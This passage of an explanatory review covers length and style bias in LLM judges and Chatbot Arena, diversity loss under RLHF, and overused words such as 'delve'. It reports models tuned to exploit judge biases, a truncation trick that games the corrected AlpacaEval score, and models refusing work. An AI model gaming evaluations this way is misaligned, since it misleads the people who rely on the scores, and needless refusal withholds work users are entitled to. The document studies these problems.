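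Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected scores with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Over 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The rise is more surprising because Arena voters also like long answers, and the Arena's ranking had no length correction at the time. Either length raised the model judge's scores more than it influenced voters, or some developers had tuned their models to score well with the judge.

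Correcting for length raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of Mistral tuned with DPO, with the best of 16 samples chosen for each answer, averaged 2,616 characters. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places, as did a Mistral model tuned with KTO. Dubois and colleagues found the largest losses among open models that had been through RLHF. They note that this is what one would expect if those models had exploited the length bias, though a leaderboard cannot show what their developers intended.

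### Style control on Chatbot Arena

From its users' votes, the Arena estimates a strength β for each model with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which the probability that A beats B is σ(β_A − β_B). In August 2024 the group that ran the site added a correction for style, which it explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences between the two answers in token count and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values and then normalises the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the model strengths β and the style coefficients γ together, so β is a model's strength when both answers have the same style. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, γ is the same for every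 model.

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1 and the two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

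These are the overall ranks of some models under each correction, with ties allowed:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift also depends on how much its style differs from that of the models it is compared with, and when length is left out, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. On the site's category of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

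GPT-4o mini's high original rank surprised observers because OpenAI had released it as a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude's tendency to refuse, as causes. Style control corrects for the lists but not for the refusals, although LMSYS said it could add words associated with refusal as a feature.

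The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a wider correction, tried in 2025, that also accounts for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat. The entry announces that the search leaderboard will instead default to plain Bradley-Terry, because style had different effects there. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, still labels the text leaderboard of 28 October 2026 as the style-controlled default view. Arena also publishes uncorrected versions of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, so an Arena score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

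Since May 2026 the regression has also corrected for two biases that appeared after Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models partway through. In these contests, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias, as LMSYS had done for length.

### When longer answers say more

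A longer answer may win because it explains more, and in that case the correction takes away credit that the model earned. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression is fitted only to votes, so it cannot distinguish such steps from padding. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about preference data applies here too, since votes alone do not show how much of a shared preference for length is bias.

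Dubois and colleagues assume that users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. They call this a simplifying assumption and do not claim that length is unrelated to quality. They defend the correction on the practical grounds that the corrected scores agree better with the Arena and are harder to manipulate.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether judges reward information or padding in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions in several styles, then used the same model to judge each set against its ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, but answers that covered all the relevant points thoroughly won. The judge therefore did not reward length for its own sake, at least with padding this crude.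 Adding a relevant but unnecessary paragraph would have been a harder test.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge three of these sets of answers. The prompt for the third set asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed. The table gives win rates in per cent. The first three columns use AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, and the last uses references similar in length to the answer being tested.

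| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | People | Model judge, raw | Model judge, corrected | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

People were about as sensitive to length as the model judge. Moving from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when the model did. This makes it less likely that the correction improved agreement with the Arena simply because model judges are more sensitive to length than people are.

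The last column is a better standard for the corrected score than the first, because people in the first column were free to reward length and the correction is meant to remove that reward. Hu and colleagues use the first column, and conclude from gaps of up to 24 points between it and the third that the correction is unreliable. Against the last column, the corrected score is 6 points too high for concise answers, 2 points too low for detailed ones and almost 10 points too low for the third set. People still preferred that third set to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers when the lengths were similar, but the corrected score puts it slightly below them, so the correction does seem to have removed credit for real quality here.

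Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which matches answer lengths before judging. They had GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and they compare every answer with a reference from its own band. The judge's win rates then came within 1.2 points of those from human judgments on all three sets. However, two answers in the same band can still differ by almost 200 words, and Hu and colleagues warn that fitting a reference to a band may change its quality.

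They used the same method to estimate how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They tested Tülu 2, an open model family with SFT and DPO versions at each of three sizes. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer.

| Size | Gain from DPO, usual references | Gain from DPO, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% to 15.7% | 10.9% to 17.9% |

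Matching the lengths reduced the gain at every model size, but between two thirds and five sixths of it remained in percentage points. The relative gain shrank more, because the SFT models also did better against shorter references. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate more than doubled with the usual references but rose by only 55% with matched ones.

### Gaming the corrected score

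A request for detail still raised Claude 2.1's corrected score by 5 points, but prompting is much less effective than it was before the correction. The prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 20 points but barely changed its corrected one. This resistance to gaming has a drawback, because people did prefer those answers.

A developer could also exploit the regression itself by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where an answer is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers would lose badly, but the regression would attribute the losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a version of the correction without safeguards gave 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression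 attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the score to 12.2%.

| Method | Correlation with the Arena | Variation under verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression with penalty | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Mean of win rates on longer and on shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

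The trick would not have been worth using on GPT-4, since every version of that model on the leaderboard had a corrected score of at least 30% without it. The trick still shows that the correction can overstate the quality of a model's answers.

AlpacaEval corrects only for length, so developers can still tune for other things the judge likes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* mentions other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own answers, and suggests adding such features to the regression. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, and correcting for length cannot be expected to solve that problem.

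Developers can similarly tune models to win human votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that this version was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena changed its policies and added the publicly released version.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing and selective reporting of scores had distorted the Arena's rankings. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 8 points too high, whatever the length of the answers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's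 facts, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

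## Output diversity after RLHF on summarisation

Length can distort diversity scores as well as win rates, but summaries of Reddit posts are short enough to limit this problem. Kirk and colleagues used these summaries to measure how PPO changes output diversity, with LLaMA-7B as the base model. After PPO, the model's summaries of the same post were much more similar to each other, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more similar.

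### Three systems from one dataset

Kirk and colleagues reused the posts and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They used these to train an SFT model and a reward model, then ran PPO from the SFT model with β = 0.05. To save computation, they froze the first 80% of the network's layers at every stage. The third system, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps show whether a change comes from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

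To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They scored the summaries with EAD averaged over sequences of one to five words, an embedding-based diversity measure, and an NLI classifier that compared individual sentences from the summaries.

### Variety within and across prompts

The paper gives the LLaMA values only in charts, so these figures are approximate. Per-prompt EAD was about 0.8 for the SFT model and 0.4 for the PPO model. Per-prompt embedding diversity fell from about 0.4 to 0.3. Across prompts, the differences were far smaller, with every system scoring about 0.85 to 0.87 on EAD and 0.75 to 0.77 on embedding diversity.

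Longer summaries could explain part of the fall in per-prompt EAD. Sixteen summaries of 40 tokens total only 640 tokens, which is too few for EAD's length correction to have much effect. But the embedding score, which isn't based on word counts, also fell.

The NLI metric showed no meaningful difference between the systems, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that all are equally diverse in a logical sense. But the metric may be uninformative here, since it gave about 0.90 both to 16 summaries of one post and to summaries of 500 different posts, which cover more subjects. Two sentences about unrelated posts seldom entail or contradict each other, so changing the subject has little effect on the score.

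Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models, an older open family from Meta, at five sizes on parts of the same dataset. The paper gives exact diversity scores for these:

| OPT model and metric | SFT, per prompt | PPO, per prompt | SFT, cross-prompt | PPO, cross-prompt | Best-of-N, cross-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 125M, embeddings | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
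| 1.3B, EAD | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.3B, embeddings | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 6.7B, EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6.7B, embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on EAD. The largest PPO model scored 0.07, so it wrote almost the same summary every time, even at a temperature of 1. The per-prompt NLI score also fell sharply for OPT models of every size, unlike for LLaMA.

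Kirk and colleagues consider their cross-prompt result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike regardless of the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a loss of per-prompt diversity. The cross-prompt difference is small on LLaMA and disappears on both metrics at the largest OPT size, although that model lost the most per-prompt diversity.

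### Best-of-N as a control

On LLaMA, best-of-16 had similar or higher cross-prompt diversity than the SFT model, as measured by EAD and embeddings. Kirk and colleagues infer that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the loss of diversity under PPO. The OPT results support this at the smaller sizes, but at 6.7 billion parameters best-of-N scored slightly lower than PPO.

The comparison also confounds the method of optimisation with its amount. Choosing the best of N samples moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16. In the chart of the PPO run on LLaMA, the divergence reaches about 15. A reward model that reduces diversity only slightly under light optimisation might reduce it more under heavy optimisation, whichever method is used. Separating the two explanations would require a PPO model stopped at a divergence near 1.8.

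### Quality on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

With GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat SFT, and best-of-16 beat both, on Reddit posts and on CNN/DM news articles, which no training stage had used. Every system did worse on the news articles by a similar amount, so PPO simply kept the lead over SFT that it already had on Reddit posts.

The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on news comparisons. People also agree with one another less often about news summaries, so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may generalise to news without any loss. That would explain why performance fell exactly as much for best-of-16 as for the SFT model that supplies its samples.

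In a small check against human judgement, two people labelled the outputs for 25 inputs from each test set. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries.

| Judge | PPO, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | PPO, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 agreed with individual human labels about 70% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with one another. But on the news articles, GPT-4 rated PPO well above SFT, while people rated the two equally. With 25 inputs per cell, either result could be due to chance. The claim that PPO summarises unfamiliar text better therefore depends mostly on GPT-4's ratings.

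PPO's advantage over SFT was clearer on instruction following. Kirk and colleagues tested this with published SFT and PPO models from AlpacaFarm, also based on LLaMA-7B. PPO beat SFT on all three test sets, with best-of-16 in between. PPO also lost much less of its performance than SFT on a set of instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance.

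### No clear change in instruction following

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models, so their main result is about summarisation. They suggest that their metrics suit outputs about a sentence long, but answers to instructions are much longer. They add that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which confounds the comparison because most of the metrics depend on length.

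The baseline may be another reason. The AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained to imitate a model already tuned with RLHF, so its outputs may have had little diversity even before PPO began.

Later experiments did find losses of diversity on instruction-following tasks. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF lowered diversity in most of its MT-Bench settings. Janiak and colleagues saw more consistent losses from DPO and KTO than from PPO. The effect also occurs outside summarisation, but its size depends on the method and the test.

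Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a finding by Karouzos and colleagues that SFT removes the most variety in some lines of models, while the preference step, DPO, removes the most in others. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people by their collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same or, more loosely, their expected similarity. If a model's collision probability is twice the human value, the model offers half as many effective choices as people do.

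One study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human value, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On solutions to programming problems, the models started both above and below the human value, from 0.74 to 1.64, and moved towards it. An SFT model can therefore be more or less varied than people. Each Reddit post in Kirk and colleagues' data has only one reference summary, so their experiment cannot show whether PPO removed variety that people also have or excess variety in the SFT model. Some of the SFT model's variety may also have consisted of bad summaries, a problem that Shypula and colleagues' quality-filtered measure is meant to address.

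### A stronger penalty gave less variety

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 for PPO on the summarisation task. Larger coefficients generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but they also lowered per-prompt diversity, so changing the penalty did not allow a trade-off between the two. If PPO reduces variety by moving the model away from the SFT model, a stronger penalty should instead restore some of it while lowering reward.

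This contradicts the formula for the optimum, under which the tuned model approaches the SFT model as β grows. As a rough estimate, if the rewards of the SFT model's summaries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal model at β = 1 would have a KL divergence of only 0.5 from the SFT model. This is less than best-of-16 can reach, so the optimal model's diversity should be close to the SFT model's. A model that is both worse and less diverse has probably not reached the optimum, so the training run is a more likely cause than the objective.

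Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. Settings chosen to work at β = 0.05 may have worked poorly with the larger coefficients. PPO estimates the penalty from individual samples, and a larger coefficient magnifies the noise in those estimates as well as the penalty.

Other experiments matched the formula's prediction. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, diversity fell continuously during training without a penalty, while a penalty preserved some of it as long as the base model was reasonably capable. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task and found that a stronger penalty spread the model's probability over more of the high-reward answers but also left more on poor ones. Kirk and colleagues' result is best taken as a warning that raising β in a real PPO run may not have the effect that theory predicts.

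### Why the objective concentrates output

Even a perfectly executed run would lose variety at the usual settings. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.1. Under the optimum formula, the ratio of their probabilities after tuning is

π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂) = exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β) = exp(0.1/β)

With β = 0.05, the better answer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model gives it 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, the model gives it 55% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning for language models, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

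Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers corresponds to 52.5% of labellers choosing one and 47.5% the other. At β = 1 the tuned model would reproduce that split, but *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Values that low turn the near-tie into a clear preference. A gap this small can easily come from something other than quality, such as labellers' taste for familiar wording or an error in the reward model.

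The same calculation applies to thousands of possible summaries of a post. Small differences in reward leave the few highest-scoring summaries with most of the probability, even if readers would have little preference among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this loss of diversity to the goal of maximising expected reward.

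### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty is reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which is an average over the tuned model's own answers. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average over the reference model's answers. It grows very large if the tuned model almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often. Many researchers have therefore expected forward KL to preserve variety and reverse KL to destroy it.

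GX-Chen and colleagues show that this expectation does not carry over to a penalty that competes with a reward. With forward KL the optimum is

π∗(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applying both formulas to the two answers above gives these shares in per cent:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
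| 0.1 | 73 / 27 | 71 / 29 |
| 0.05 | 88 / 12 | 81 / 19 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 / 0.005 | 95 / 5 |
| 0.001 | 100 / almost 0 | 99.5 / 0.5 |

Forward and reverse KL penalties both concentrate the output as β falls. Under either penalty, the relative odds of two equally rewarded answers stay the same at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities.

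When two answers have different rewards, β determines which one the optimum favours. In one of their examples, a fairly common answer has a reward of 0.75 and one about a seventh as likely has a reward of 1. Above β ≈ 0.13 the optimum favours the common answer, and below it the rare one. The two are equally likely only at that value, and another pair of answers would need a different one. No single β can therefore keep all good answers reasonably likely.

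The table also shows a difference at small β, where forward KL leaves the second answer rare but still possible to sample. This may be why *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) is more favourable to forward KL. In its experiments on problems with verifiable answers, models trained with reverse KL converged on one style of solution, while those trained with forward KL kept several. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty also became less likely to solve a problem in at least one of k attempts.

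That paper likens forward KL to rehearsal because forward KL keeps training the model on answers from the reference distribution. With reverse KL, the model learns only from answers it still produces, so a style that has dropped out of its samples is unlikely to return. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is about the final optimum, but forward KL can have an advantage in a finite training run even where the two optima are equally narrow.

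### Rewarding rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum itself is diverse. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Every good answer y gets the new reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

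which is higher the rarer the answer was. Suppose that two good answers have reference probabilities of 80% and 20%, and β = 0.05. The rare one receives a bonus of 0.05 · log 4, or 0.07. When the new reward enters the optimum formula for reverse KL, π_ref(y) cancels, and all good answers end up equally likely.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output 1 or 2 at random, and both answers received a reward of 1. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up outputting a single number, usually 1, which the base model had already favoured. With MARA, many runs output the two numbers about equally often.

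In a second experiment, closer to ordinary preference tuning, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on prompts from real chat conversations with a learned reward model, then tested on creative questions. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The held-out reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Held-out reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
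| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward version of MARA gave about 0.7 more distinct answers than RLOO, roughly twice the standard error of that difference. The reverse version's gain was well within the standard error. Embedding diversity fell under every method, and MARA did not restore it. EAD rose under every method, including ordinary GRPO and RLOO, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that it fell on summaries.

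MARA also removes a protection that the KL penalty normally provides. Above the threshold, an answer's probability at the optimum no longer depends on its probability under the reference model. If the reward model gives a high score to strange text that the reference model would almost never produce, that text becomes as likely as the best ordinary answer. The method therefore needs a reward that is reliable even on unusual text, which is easier to guarantee when a program checks for a 1 or a 2 than when a learned model scores a summary.

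## Favoured words and typical phrasing in preference data

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference among labellers into a strong habit in the model, as the formula for the optimum shows. Researchers have studied whether labellers prefer particular words, of which "delve" is the best known, and whether they prefer phrasing to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability.

### Finding the overused words

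In early 2024 people began to point out on social media that "delve", "intricate" and a few similar words had become much more common in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched for such words systematically in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. They compared word frequencies in 2020 and 2024. They then went through the words with the largest increases by hand, discarding any whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained words.

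They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had the largest increase on PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

The 21 words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training data. Another theory was that labellers in countries such as Nigeria had passed on words common in their own English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from many varieties of English. But the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure the frequency of a word that occurs a few times per million.

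They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 could predict the abstracts. The base model predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well, with per-word entropies of 1.62 and 1.63. The chat model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better, with an entropy of 0.89 against 1.05 for the human ones. This suggests that post-training causes the overuse of these 21 words, though ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in other ways.

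### A base model and its tuned version

A second study compared the words themselves. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had it continue them. They used both the base model and the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further with methods that included SFT and DPO. Each model wrote over 2 million words. These are some of the words that became more frequent, in occurrences per million:

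| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The reported increase of 8,343% for "nuanced" is very imprecise, because its frequency of 0.6 per million in the base model's text corresponds to only one or two occurrences. The evidence for "underscore" is firmer, since the word occurred about ten times in that text and became 29 times as frequent. The result for "radar" is an accident of sampling, as several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model continued with the subject.

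The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model. It used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. Post-training therefore moved the model away from human usage on these words.

This comparison cannot show which part of post-training was responsible. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most plausible cause because none of the other differences between the two models, including instruction tuning, is known to produce overuse. But supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another model could teach that model's vocabulary directly.

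### Whether people choose these words

If preference tuning is the cause, people should tend to choose texts that contain these words. To test this, Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on its frequency f in the two models' text:

score(w) = [f_Instruct(w) − f_Base(w)] / [10 · f_Base(w)]

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Nuanced" adds 8.3 and "underscore" adds 2.8, while "of", which became only 2% more frequent, adds 0.002.

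Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward kept the versions that were 90 to 110 words long. They then removed any that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier study, because "delve" had become notorious. From the remaining 8,710 they built 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and their lengths were almost the same.

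The researchers recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in South-East Asia, because technology companies often hire labellers in the Global South. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time (chi-square test against an even split, p < 0.01).

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The test treats all ratings as independent, but they concern only 30 pairs, and each participant rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its z-score of 33.2 compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

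The preference also varied between words. Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it did not. Juzek and Ward, who noticed this pattern only after the experiment, suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off. Their 2024 study had a similar result. In 607 ratings by people in India, participants tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, and showed no significant preference in the other pairs.

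If the 52.4% is accurate, it could still matter, because at the usual values of β the optimal policy turns a near-tie of this size into a clear preference. However, each pair contrasted extremes in the use of these words among many versions of an abstract, and two ordinary answers would usually differ less.

The experiment tests whether people similar to labellers prefer texts with these words, but not whether such preferences caused the overuse. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on the choices, and they acknowledge that the high-scoring texts may also have differed in sentence structure or other respects. A more direct test would tune the same SFT model twice, once on ordinary preference pairs and once on pairs balanced for the suspect words, much as Singhal and colleagues balanced their data for length.

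### Favoured words at each training stage

Checkpoints from each training stage of an open model can show when a habit appears. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers to 96 prompts from 105 models and then followed several open models through training. Most of the shift towards answers that other models also gave came from SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning had little effect on this shift, and in Tülu 3 they slightly reversed it.

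Given the prompt "Pick a word", the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, "serendipity" was its most common answer, given 14% of the time, although the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. The share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Choosing a single word is a different task from writing an abstract, and part of the change from base to SFT is that the model learns to answer at all. Even so, a favoured word can appear before preference tuning and become less common during it, so the Llama comparison alone is not enough to determine which stage was responsible.

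Favourite constructions are hard to explain for the same reason. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the decisive cause of the overuse of "not X but Y", but acknowledges that this extrapolates from research on single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a related construction in Mandarin at different stages of training. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text. Of 12 open checkpoints, which included base, SFT and DPO versions, ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. SFT and DPO therefore do not always produce the habit. Commercial models may have it because of their developers' data or some other difference, such as model size.

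Newer models also have favourite words, though these vary with genre and language. *Antislop* (2025) ranked the words that each of 67 models overused most relative to human text. "Flickered" was in the top 120 for 98.5% of the models, and "muttered" for 82%. The 20 most widely shared words come mostly from fiction, and "delve" is not among them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-4.1 with human text in 34 languages, which found that the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" in 24 of them. The model may have learned this preference mainly from English tuning data and carried it over to other languages.

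### Typicality bias

Labellers may also favour conventional text in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people like familiar things and more readily believe what is easy to read. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, and write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

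where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a pretrained model, then used logistic regression to predict which answer in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its partner would have about a 59% chance of the higher rating.

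A typical answer may be clearer or better organised than a less typical one that is equally correct, which gives people good reason to find it more helpful. The regression also had no term for length. Longer answers often have a higher average log-probability, so length bias may account for part of α.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on four more preference datasets with five pretrained models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because the pairs could not be matched for correctness and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset. Skobelev and colleagues point out that if the bias is real, collecting more preferences of the same kind will not remove it, unlike errors that shrink with more data.

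### How the bias sharpens a distribution

Under the earlier formula for the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Typicality bias changes this because the more common answer now has the higher reward. Substituting the new reward into the formula gives

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp([r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)]/β)

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) = π_ref^(α/β), the bias adds α/β to the exponent of π_ref. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The result is

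π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Suppose three equally useful answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α = β, the exponent is 2, so the tuned probabilities are the squares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, each divided by their sum, 0.38.

| α/β | Exponent | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
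| 4 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

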